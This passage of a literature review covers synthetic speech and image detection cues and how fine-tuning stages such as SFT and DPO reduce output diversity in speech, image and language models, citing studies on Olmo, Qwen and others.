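*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several prosody-based detectors, each of which relies on an assumption about what machines get wrong. Some assume that synthetic speech expresses emotion imperfectly. Others look for anomalies in jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, or in formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Such detectors are easy to explain in court, but they depend on the language. In Mandarin, for example, pitch changes the meaning of a word, so normal pitch movement differs from that in English.

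Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, compared pitch with other signs of synthetic speech. They built five small detectors, each for one flaw, and trained them on real recordings that they had deliberately damaged. For the pitch detector, they shifted and shuffled short pieces of the pitch contour or squeezed the contour towards its median. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a unit-selection system, which should have many pitch jumps. The detectors for over-smoothed spectra and damaged phase (the alignment of a sound's component waves) each reached 0.98 on a system expected to have the flaw they target.

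The researchers then converted the scores into a common measure of evidence, where 0 favours neither answer and positive values favour a fake. The table gives the averages for real and synthetic speech in three collections. The last two include newer generators.

| Flaw | ASVspoof 2019 (real / synthetic) | ASVspoof 5 (real / synthetic) | SpoofCeleb (real / synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch jumps or flattening | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
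| Over-smoothed spectrum | −0.10 / 0.02 | −0.16 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.24 |
| Damaged phase | −0.39 / 0.23 | −0.14 / 0.14 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| Uneven energy | −0.49 / 0.55 | −0.25 / −0.19 | −1.10 / −0.96 |
| Stray tones | −0.09 / 0.13 | −0.13 / −0.11 | −0.36 / 0.21 |

Pitch gave almost no evidence of whether speech was synthetic in any collection, but this was a test of one small detector that summarises each pitch contour in ten numbers, and a better one might do more. The over-smoothing detector tests reduced variance more directly, by checking whether spectra change too little from moment to moment. It worked weakly on ASVspoof 5, but on SpoofCeleb, which uses recordings made outside the studio, real speech looked *more* over-smoothed than synthetic speech. Damaged phase was the only flaw that was stronger in synthetic speech than in real speech in all three collections without depending on a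 few generators. The stray tones in SpoofCeleb came almost entirely from systems that use one component, WaveGlow.

Timing seemed to work better. Adding a detector for silences that are too short and too uniform cut the combined system's equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common) from about 20% to 12% on ASVspoof 2019. Negroni and colleagues are cautious about this improvement because earlier research had identified silence length as a quirk of that dataset.

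Large neural detectors, which learn from examples what signs to look for, do much better than these small ones on standard tests. Cuccovillo and colleagues argue that they mostly pick up traces of the vocoder, the component that turns a spectrogram or similar features into sound. Compressing a genuine recording with a neural audio codec also leaves such traces. When the researchers passed real recordings through several codecs, recent detectors became much less accurate for all but one codec. They recommend training detectors on real speech that has gone through the same vocoders as the fakes, so that the trace no longer separates the two.

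Another approach compares a suspect recording with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker. This avoids having to define normal speech for everyone, but it can raise false alarms if the genuine recordings are old or come from a different microphone.

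## Measuring noise, texture and sameness in generated images

The claim that generated images vary less than photographs can mean two things. A single generated image might contain less fine-grained randomness than a photograph, or a set of generated images might be more alike than a set of photographs. Neither implies the other. For example, a camera that takes ten frames in a second records different noise in each of ten nearly identical pictures. Evidence for the first claim is mixed, because some generators' images contain less of this randomness than photographs and others' contain more. The second claim has much better support, at least for images made from a single prompt.

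### Camera noise

When a camera photographs an evenly lit grey wall, neighbouring pixels record slightly different values because light arrives at random and the electronics add fluctuations. An image generator has no sensor and can only imitate the noise in its training photographs. In *RealHD*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a detector that relies on this imitation being imperfect, and collected over 730,000 real and generated images to test it on.

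Their software first estimates the image without its noise. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving most weight to those whose surroundings look similar. Subtracting this smoothed image x̂ from the original x leaves a noise map, η = x − x̂. The software resizes the map to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, cuts it into blocks and sorts the noise values in each block into bins. If pₖ is the share of values in bin k, the block's entropy is

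H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

A block whose values fall evenly into eight bins has an entropy of 3 bits, while one with 90% of its values in one bin and 10% in another has 0.47 bits. A neural network then uses the grid of block entropies to classify the image.

On the RealHD images, Xception, a standard network, reached an AUROC of 0.952 from the pictures themselves and 0.999 from the block entropies. It did almost exactly as well from the noise map alone, so most of the gain came from isolating the noise rather than measuring its entropy.

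These results don't show that generated images are *less* random. The bins span the range of noise values in each image, so doubling the noise everywhere would leave the entropy unchanged. The network can also use differences in either direction. Yu and colleagues argue only that the noise in generated images differs from sensor noise. Their real images include about 55,000 artworks and some frames from television archives, where the fine texture comes from brushwork or video compression as well as a sensor.

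### Smooth patches

A clear sky contains little except noise, so missing noise should be easiest to notice there. Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026), in *EIB-Net*, call this "the smoother, the faker". They argue that training mainly rewards generators for getting the whole scene right and puts little pressure on them to get plain regions right. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection*, add that in diffusion models, fine detail is fainter than large shapes, so the noise added during training hides it first and leaves the network a weaker signal to learn from. They report that smooth areas keep slight fluctuations in photographs but are too smooth in generated images.

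EIB-Net finds the smoothest patch of an image. For each pixel, it multiplies the pixel's value by four, subtracts the values of its four nearest neighbours and ignores the sign. A pixel of 103 surrounded by pixels of 100 scores 12, and a pixel on a flat surface scores 0. It does the same with the diagonal neighbours, at a lower weight, and adds up the results over the patch. Zhang, Ma and Cao call the total "image entropy", but it measures roughness and involves no probabilities.

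One study cut each image into 16 patches and trained detectors on one patch per image. A detector given only the smoothest patch did about as well as one given the whole image, and it learned faster. The roughest patch gave the worst results.

That comparison lacks an obvious control, a patch picked at random. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on EIB-Net, added one in *Look Closer*. On face images, accuracy was 98.78% with a random patch, 98.66% with the smoothest, 94.91% with the roughest and 99.01% with the whole image. A random patch is the smoothest one only a sixteenth of the time, so if the evidence were concentrated in smooth areas, random patches should have done clearly worse. When they cut the images into quarters instead, a patch of medium roughness reached 99.66% and the smoothest reached 97.86%. These are the best accuracies from each training run,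 so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Very rough patches seem less informative, but smooth ones have no particular advantage.

### Texture entropy goes both ways

*Look Closer* also tests directly whether generated images have lower entropy, using 12 sets of generated images. The researchers converted each image to greyscale, shrank it to 256 × 256 pixels and measured how sharply the brightness changed at each point. They sorted these changes into 16 levels and counted how often each pair of levels occurred side by side. An image with many different neighbouring pairs has high entropy.

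The ratio of the average entropy of real images to that of generated images was about 1.35 for DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, 0.92 for Wukong, and below 1 for several other generators. Generated images were therefore less random than real ones in some sets and more random in others, and the two groups overlapped heavily within each set. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the results are evidence against a universal rule that generated images have low entropy.

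They describe the analysis as exploratory, and sorting the brightness changes into levels differently could change which group came out higher. A more important limit is that shrinking an image removes most of its sensor noise. If software averages each 4 × 4 square of a 1,024-pixel image into one pixel, independent noise falls to a quarter of its strength. The 12-set comparison is therefore good evidence about texture but weak evidence about camera noise at full resolution.

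Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, found the same inconsistency with a similar measure, an entropy based on pairs of neighbouring brightness values. For each of five generators, they compared 1,000 generated images with 1,000 real ones. Entropy differed strongly for BigGAN and VQDM, differed in the opposite direction for Stable Diffusion, and did not differ significantly for Midjourney (p = 0.75). If the values follow bell curves, the test statistics imply AUROCs of about 0.76 for BigGAN, 0.74 for VQDM and, with the rule reversed, 0.60 for Stable Diffusion. The results for the fifth generator, GLIDE, are identical to those for Stable Diffusion in every test, probably because of a copying error.

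The contrast of Midjourney's images differed from that of real images by about as much as the entropy of VQDM's images did. A generator can match photographs on one measure of texture and differ from them on another.

### Faces with the main features removed

Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Characterization of Low-Correlation Signals in AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared 10,000 real and 10,000 generated faces using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the original images, the statistic was 0.089 for entropy, 0.380 for the standard deviation of pixel values and 0.537 for fractal dimension, a measure of how rough the texture is.

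The researchers saw no clear separation in these figures, but that understates the difference in fractal dimension. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best single cutoff classifies a share (1 + D)/2 of them correctly, where D is the statistic. That share is 54% for entropy, barely better than chance, but 69% for standard deviation and 77% for fractal dimension.

They then used principal component analysis to find the broad patterns that account for most of the variation in the images, and removed the strongest 24 to 32. In the fine detail that remained, the statistic rose to about 0.99 for entropy and practically 1 for standard deviation. A well-placed cutoff would therefore separate the two groups almost completely.

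This complete separation deserves some suspicion because the real and generated faces came from two different online collections, and any difference in how those collections resized or compressed their pictures would also remain in the fine detail. The statistic also has no direction, so a value of 1 is equally consistent with generated faces having more or less residual variation than real ones.

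### Compression, resizing and subject matter

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, saves space by storing fine detail, including noise, less precisely. When Yu and colleagues applied mild JPEG compression (quality 90), the AUROC of their three noise-entropy detectors fell from above 0.99 to between 0.57 and 0.77. Two of the three then did worse than the same networks working from ordinary images. At quality 50, the three ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, which is close to guessing. Yu and colleagues describe the entropy method as more robust to compression, but their results support that at every quality level for only one network.

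Resizing similarly reduces detection accuracy. The accuracy of the best patch-based detector that Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained for one benchmark fell from 93.4% to 86.8% on images at half their original size, and to 80.7% after JPEG compression.

Compression can also create a difference where none existed. Yu and colleagues criticise GenImage, a widely used benchmark, because its photographs contain compression artifacts. A detector trained on compressed photographs and clean generated images could learn to recognise JPEG compression, and comparing the noise in the two sets would partly measure the difference in file format. Yumlembam and colleagues drew their images from GenImage, so this could have affected their results.

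An image of a crowd takes more bits to store than an image of a blue sky, so a set with more skies will have lower average entropy whether people or machines made it. A fair test would match every pair of images on subject, resolution and file history, and none of these comparisons does all three.

### Ten pictures from one prompt

The second claim is easier to test, since a researcher can ask a generator for the same picture several times. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) took 50 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had three current generators each make ten images per caption. They computed Vendi Scores from the embeddings of DINOv2, a vision network. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had an average score of 2.16, meaning its ten images were as diverse as 2.16 completely different ones. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 scored 3.77 and FLUX.2-flex scored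 3.25.

Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (*T-DIG*, 2026) made four images per prompt from different random starting noise and rescaled the Vendi Score to run from 0 to 1. Qwen-Image scored 0.209, which corresponds to 1 + 3 × 0.209 = 1.63 distinct images out of four. The table converts their scores back to numbers of distinct images and adds results for several fast generators from *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026).

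| Generator | Images per prompt | Effective number of distinct images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 10 | 2.16 | Triaridis and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-flex | 10 | 3.25 | Triaridis and colleagues |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 10 | 3.77 | Triaridis and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 4 | 1.63 | Khanuja and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B (fast) | 4 | 1.68 | Khanuja and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 4 | 2.03 | Khanuja and colleagues |
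| SDXL-Turbo (fast) | 4 | 2.00 | Harrington and colleagues |
| Flux.1 [schnell] (fast) | 4 | 2.01 | Harrington and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B (fast) | 8 | 2.14 | *Don't Settle at the Mode!* |

The sources use different prompts and score similarity differently, so only rows from the same source are comparable. Still, every generator is well below the maximum.

People also notice the sameness. Khanuja and colleagues asked raters to score how much each set of images varied in a requested attribute, such as dog breed, and the ordinary sets averaged between 2.4 and 3.9 out of 10. Raters saw each set beside a deliberately varied one, which may have lowered the scores. Ratings can also depend on which attribute people consider, since four pictures of an apple could differ in background and lighting while every apple is red. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity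 in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, therefore have people judge diversity for one named attribute at a time, such as the apple's colour. They also conclude that current models often produce homogeneous images.

A short caption leaves most of a picture open, and generators tend to fill the gaps in the same way each time. Triaridis and colleagues tried adding the missing details to the prompt. When a language model rewrote the caption separately for each image, GPT Image 2's score rose from 2.16 to 3.19, but MAI-Image-2.5's fell from 3.77 to 3.44. They then drew details, such as a low camera angle, at random from a list compiled from real photographs and had a language model work them into the prompt. All three generators scored about 6.7. The generators could produce much more variety than they did by default, but only when the prompt supplied it.

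### Faster generators

Many released generators use distillation, in which a fast "student" network learns to do in one to four steps what a slower "teacher" does in dozens. *STRIDE* (2026) summarises research showing that the student produces less varied images for a given prompt than the teacher because its first step already settles the layout. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this loss of variety from the older problem of generators leaving out whole categories of image.

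Some of the lost diversity can be recovered. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), further training of a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium raised average diversity from 0.213 to 0.290, measured with a newer version of DINOv2 on 5,000 prompts with ten images each. Diversity rose for 92% of the prompts.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen-Image, which is not a few-step model, scored lowest of the four models that Khanuja and colleagues compared. Guidance and reward tuning probably contribute, but changing the guidance strength recovered only a small part of the variety that Khanuja and colleagues got from Qwen-Image by changing the prompts.

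### Does different starting noise help?

Each image begins as random noise, so choosing better noise might give more varied pictures. Harrington and colleagues tested this on SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell]. Ordinary sets of four images from these models scored about 2. Picking the four most varied images out of 64 candidates raised the scores to 2.77 and 2.47. Adjusting the starting noise step by step to make the four images differ more raised the scores to 4.00 and 2.75, and an automatic measure of image quality barely changed.

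A perfect 4.00 out of 4 is less impressive than it looks, because the adjustment worked on the same kind of DINOv2 features that the score uses. DreamSim, a separate measure trained on people's judgements of similarity, rose from 0.262 to 0.457 for SDXL-Turbo. That is a large gain, but the four images may still have had features in common.

Harrington and colleagues also tried "pink" random noise, which, like natural images, is stronger in its broad patterns than in its fine ones. Without any search or adjustment, it raised the scores only slightly, to 2.14 and 2.21. So these models can produce a wide range of pictures, but ordinary random draws seldom show that range.

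Searching gave smaller gains in *T-DIG*. Choosing four images from 128 candidates raised Qwen-Image's effective number of distinct images from 1.63 to 1.84, and across the models it took between 3 and 22 times as much computation. Khanuja and colleagues' own method instead started all four images from the same noise and had a trained language model write four different prompts, which raised the number to 2.63. For Qwen-Image, at least, the prompt's wording affects the picture far more than the noise does.

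### Comparisons with photographs

Ten real photographs that all fit one caption would also score below 10, since each would contain a cat and a teddy bear, so part of the gap between 2.16 and 10 comes from the shared caption. Most research on single prompts compares generated sets only with one another, so the evidence that generated images are similar is stronger than the evidence for how much less varied they are than real photographs.

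*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares real images with those from some older generators, using a relative of the Vendi Score that measures variety among images with the same label or caption. With 20,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the real images scored 54.15, DiT 49.95, LDM 47.86, ADM 22.47 and BigGAN 17.04. On captioned photographs from MS-COCO, the real images scored 40.52, SDXL 30.25 and PixArt-Σ 25.25. The best generators scored about 92% as high as the real images for simple labels and 75% as high for captions. The gaps widened as the number of images grew, so a small test would understate them.

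*GeoDiv* (2026) compares pictures of everyday things in different countries, scoring variety in the objects, their backgrounds, and how affluent and well kept the scenes look. A set of real photographs had the highest diversity and images from Flux the lowest, with either 10 or 250 images for each object in each country. The real photographs came from many people, like the human essays in earlier comparisons, while each generated set came from one model.

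## Language models before and after tuning

Comparing checkpoints, the versions of one model saved at successive stages of training, avoids the earlier problem of comparing one model with many people. Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts at the same settings. Neighbouring checkpoints share an architecture and pretraining, so a difference in the variety of their answers should come from the stage between them.

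This design cannot show whether a stage's method or its training data caused a difference, because each stage combines the two. Base models continue raw text while tuned models take prompts in a chat format, so the first comparison also changes how researchers prompt the model. If one stage removes much of the variety, later stages have less left to remove.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of output diversity after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. Summaries were less diverse after RLHF, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across prompts. The researchers found no clear difference when models followed general instructions.

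### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The story prompts that Karouzos and colleagues gave to Olmo 3 were one of 15 tasks, which ranged from summarising news and writing code to discussing contested values. The full study compared 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. For each checkpoint, the researchers removed any visible reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between 16 answers to each prompt.

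The checkpoints follow three routes from one base model. The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models, then DPO, then automatic-reward tuning. The Instruct line had the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to automatic-reward tuning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

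| Line | SFT | DPO | Automatic-reward tuning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's first figure reflects two rounds of SFT, because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Diversity fell to 38% of the base level after the first round, then rose to 62% after the second, which used broader data. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources for the increase, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects.

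DPO removed 23 of the Instruct line's remaining 62 points, or about 37%, but only about 11% of what the Think line had left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after the Think line's SFT, the preferred and rejected answers were both close to the model's typical answer, leaving DPO little difference to widen. Automatic-reward tuning slightly increased diversity in one line and slightly reduced it in the other. On grade-school maths problems, it removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line.

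The two lines finished at nearly the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. But both lines passed through the same collapsed checkpoint, which weakens that inference. A fairer test would train the base model directly on the Instruct data, and none of the 13 checkpoints was trained that way.

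The RL-Zero result is also only weakly reassuring, because training barely changed these models, and a barely changed model will keep its diversity. They scored between 50% and 61% on the grade-school problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their stories won about as often as they lost in comparisons with the base model's stories. The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

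Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the developers recommend 1 for the base model. The base model would have given more varied answers at that setting, so the gap users see in practice may be larger.

They also tested whether always reasoning first made the Think models' answers similar. Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on six tasks and did not restore diversity, apart from a small gain on stories. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the models' weights and that changes made at the time of use can't fix it alone. The first conclusion follows from the test, but the second is too broad because they tried only one such change.

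### Varied words, similar ideas and fewer mistakes

On story prompts, wording grew more varied and meaning less varied, and this pattern was fairly general. Across all tasks, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Lexical diversity held steady or rose between the start and end of tuning, though the automatic-reward stage lowered it on nearly every task.

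Another measure suggests that the answers were not simply paraphrases. Karouzos and colleagues used software that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Its score is near 0 when answers imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to conflict. Stories from the final Think and Instruct models scored 1.12 and 1.02, so they described incompatible events even though their embeddings were close.

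Some of the lost diversity was only variety among wrong answers. A model that solves a problem correctly eight times and fails in eight different ways will look more varied than one that is right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks where correctness could be checked. They found that 83% of the loss remained for instruction following, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another.

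Stories have no correct answer to filter by. After tuning, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Repetition makes it less useful to check a model's answers against one another. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts at a grade-school problem improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little to gain, but 16 near-identical answers also provide hardly any independent evidence.

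### A different measure on an older model

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, checked the pattern on four stages of the earlier Olmo 2 without using embeddings. They fed ten answers to one prompt into a separate base model, one after another, and measured how surprising the last answer was given the others. If the answers share a plot, a style or a template, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. They then multiplied this surprisal by a factor that falls when the answers are implausible, so gibberish would not count as diverse.

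On 150 general prompts, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after automatic-reward tuning. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the drop. On 39 prompts chosen because they have many good answers, it accounted for about 63%. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff, so these drops can't be an effect of low-temperature or top-p sampling. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that ordinary SFT significantly reduced the diversity of Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

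### Stories compared with human stories

All of these losses are measured from the base model, which may vary more or less than people do. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, also compared models with human writers. They cut off 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site at four points, and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue each one five times. The original ending served as the human continuation, so the model and the author started from the same context.

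The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*. The style measure uses embeddings designed to ignore content. The last row measures how unevenly a story moves between topics, with higher values for stories that dwell on one subject and then jump to another.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Automatic-reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
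| Distance from the human range of styles | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic changes within a story | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

SFT removed 86% of the base model's variance in style, which brought the variance close to the human level. DPO then cut it to about half the human level. After SFT, the stories varied about as much as human ones but around a different centre, and they were further from human style than before SFT.

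The five continuations of each opening also became more alike. Their variance fell to 83% of the base level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO, so most of the drop came at the preference stage. Part of the drop after SFT may come from the prompt format, since the base model received only the story's opening, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue it.

Tuning also changed the model's emotional range. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. On this measure, tuning brought the model closer to human writing, from about 27 points too high to about 12.5 points too low, although Li, Zhu and colleagues say that it left the model further from human writing than it began.

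The tuned model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever source it was continuing. The largest distance in style between any two of the three human sources was 0.61, but the largest between the final model's continuations of them was 0.01. The model's default style was closer to the workshop and self-published stories, so its continuations of *The New Yorker* stories lost the most of their source's style. A comparison with self-published fiction alone would have made the model look fairly faithful to its source.

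Li, Zhu and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Emotional intensity and unevenness fell with tuning in all three families, but style narrowed less consistently. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flatter.

### Tuned models that vary too much

Tuning doesn't always leave a model's output less varied than human work. Among the instruction-tuned models in the programming experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, both Gemma models started out writing programs that were more alike in structure than the human ones, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

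The results of further training also depended on the amount of human data. On the opinion surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to keep every model's typical answer diversity within 10% of the human level, but smaller amounts could move it further away. One Qwen model began close to the human level, but early in training on the General Social Survey its answers matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did, and then it recovered. In a separate test on an artificial language, small networks trained from scratch varied too much with the smallest samples and too little with most of the larger ones.

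Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more SFT examples made a model's stories *less* varied, which looks like the opposite result. The results differ because Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from thousands of people, whereas Springer and colleagues used a standard set of instructions and responses. In both cases the model moved towards the variety of its training data.

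Springer and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories each. One set covered 5 topics, another 14 and a third 48, in equal proportions. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the fewer the fine-tuned model wrote about. Since only the data changed, this is stronger evidence about the role of data than the Olmo comparisons, where the starting point changed too.

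Narrow training data may also explain why larger models can lose more variety in tuning. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, the variety of generated stories increased with size in base models but decreased with size in tuned ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit narrow training data more closely. The tuned versions were public releases, which usually go through preference tuning too, so this comparison alone can't show that SFT caused the effect.

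### When the model can no longer take the other side

A model that gives the same view every time may still be able to argue another view on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning removes that ability as well. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They tuned models towards one side and checked them throughout training. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

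Under SFT, the models gave the trained side's answer to nearly all new questions before they had seen the whole training set once. Their ability to take the other side when instructed declined more gradually, and it declined further under DPO and RLHF when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. The effect carried over to topics left out of training. It appeared later in free-form answers, and for a while some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

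Dierking and colleagues also gave the models a description of one side and asked which of the two answers matched it. The models' success at this fell at about the same rate, so most failures came from not recognising the other view and only a few from refusing to express it. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o could still describe a distribution of answers that it failed to produce.

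A short round of training on the recognition questions reversed the loss, raising the Llama models' ability to take either side from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery. The original training was also more one-sided than that of commercial models, so the experiment shows what such training can do but doesn't measure how much steerability released models have lost.

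### Remedies and their results

The easiest way to get more varied output from a tuned model is to ask for it. Springer and colleagues asked tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one reply. Asking for several stories worked best, but they were still less varied than those of the base models. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording a prompt made answers more varied without clearly producing more ideas.

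String Seed of Thought is a more elaborate prompt that tells the model to generate a random string and use it as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. Average embedding distance over four sets of creative and scientific prompts rose from 0.174 to 0.230, but the quality score on one of the four sets fell from 4.90 to 0.46. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

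Springer and colleagues changed the training data instead. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage giving its topic, setting, characters and so on, so the model learned to produce a wide range of them. During SFT, they trained the model on the responses but did not train it to predict the tags. The finished model first writes some tags and then a response that fits them. Its choice of subject therefore comes from the broad pretraining data, and its manner of writing from the narrower SFT data.

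The table shows the variety of stories, measured as the average entropy of eight features such as genre and location, and the share of the variety lost in SFT that the tags recovered.

| Model size (parameters) | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

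Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. One weakness is that the same language model wrote the tags and later labelled the stories, so it may have been good at spotting the kinds of variety that the tags introduced. But the tagged models also gave more varied answers on three sets of chat prompts, where the researchers measured variety with embeddings instead of labels. The main obstacle is that the method didn't work well without the tagged pretraining, so developers would have to pretrain their models again.

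*Forty Shades of Blue* changes the reward with a method called MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles using plain instructions such as "You are role 3". Every role answers each prompt, and an answer earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original Qwen3-8B gave 18. With reasoning switched off, average embedding distance on the four sets of prompts rose from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for the best version of DivPO, an earlier method that favors rare, high-quality answers. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. On one of the four sets, which asked for ideas for future scientific papers, the distance rose only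 from 0.155 to 0.176, while DivPO reached 0.233.

Both parts of the reward, quality and diversity, were necessary. The original model, given the roles but no training, produced much less varied answers, and training for quality alone made them less varied still. Training for diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

The accuracy figures come from ordinary use without the roles, so they don't show that the varied answers were good. With reasoning switched on, the average distance between answers to open-ended chat prompts reached 0.909. This is about the same as the distance between answers to unrelated prompts in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, although the two measurements used different embedding models. At the same time, quality on another set of creative prompts fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so some of the extra variety may come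 from answers that strayed from the question.

Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target mix of views and penalising the model for departing from it. In theory, the best policy is a compromise between the target and what ordinary reward tuning would produce. Suppose reward tuning alone would make the model express one view 99% of the time, and the target is an even split. Weighting the two equally would reduce that view's share to about 91%, and giving the target nine tenths of the weight would reduce it to about 61%. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view don't change. In two preliminary tests, a Llama model moved closer to its target on one cultural dimension while learning to favour one side of another dimension.

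### Preference tuning, training data or tuning in general

Tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output. The second round of SFT in Olmo 3's Instruct line widened it, and training on enough human answers brought models to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. The SFT data are the best-supported cause of the first large loss of variety, because when Springer and colleagues changed only the variety of the training stories, the variety of the model's output changed in the same direction.

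Most of the loss of variety in the Think line and in Olmo 2 came before preference tuning, so preference tuning can't be the main cause there. It is a second cause where SFT has left some variety. DPO removed more than a third of the variety the Instruct line still had, and it cut the variance in style of the *New Yorker* continuations from near the human level to half that level. This fits the earlier calculation that reward tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty. None of these experiments changed the preference data while keeping the method fixed, so they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the data.

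Base models are the clearest counterexample to the idea that machine text has low variance. The 32-billion-parameter base model's stories varied in style six times as much as human ones. Low variance is at most a sign that developers tuned a model on narrow data or narrow preferences. Most public chatbots have gone through such tuning, but a determined user can choose a model that hasn't.

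## Speech and image generators before and after tuning

Reward tuning can also reduce variety in speech and image generators. The best-documented case in speech is a call-centre voice whose pitch flattened after its developers rewarded accurate transcription. In some experiments, image generators lost about half of the variety among their pictures, and methods that reward variety recovered only part of that loss.

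### A clearer voice that listeners liked less

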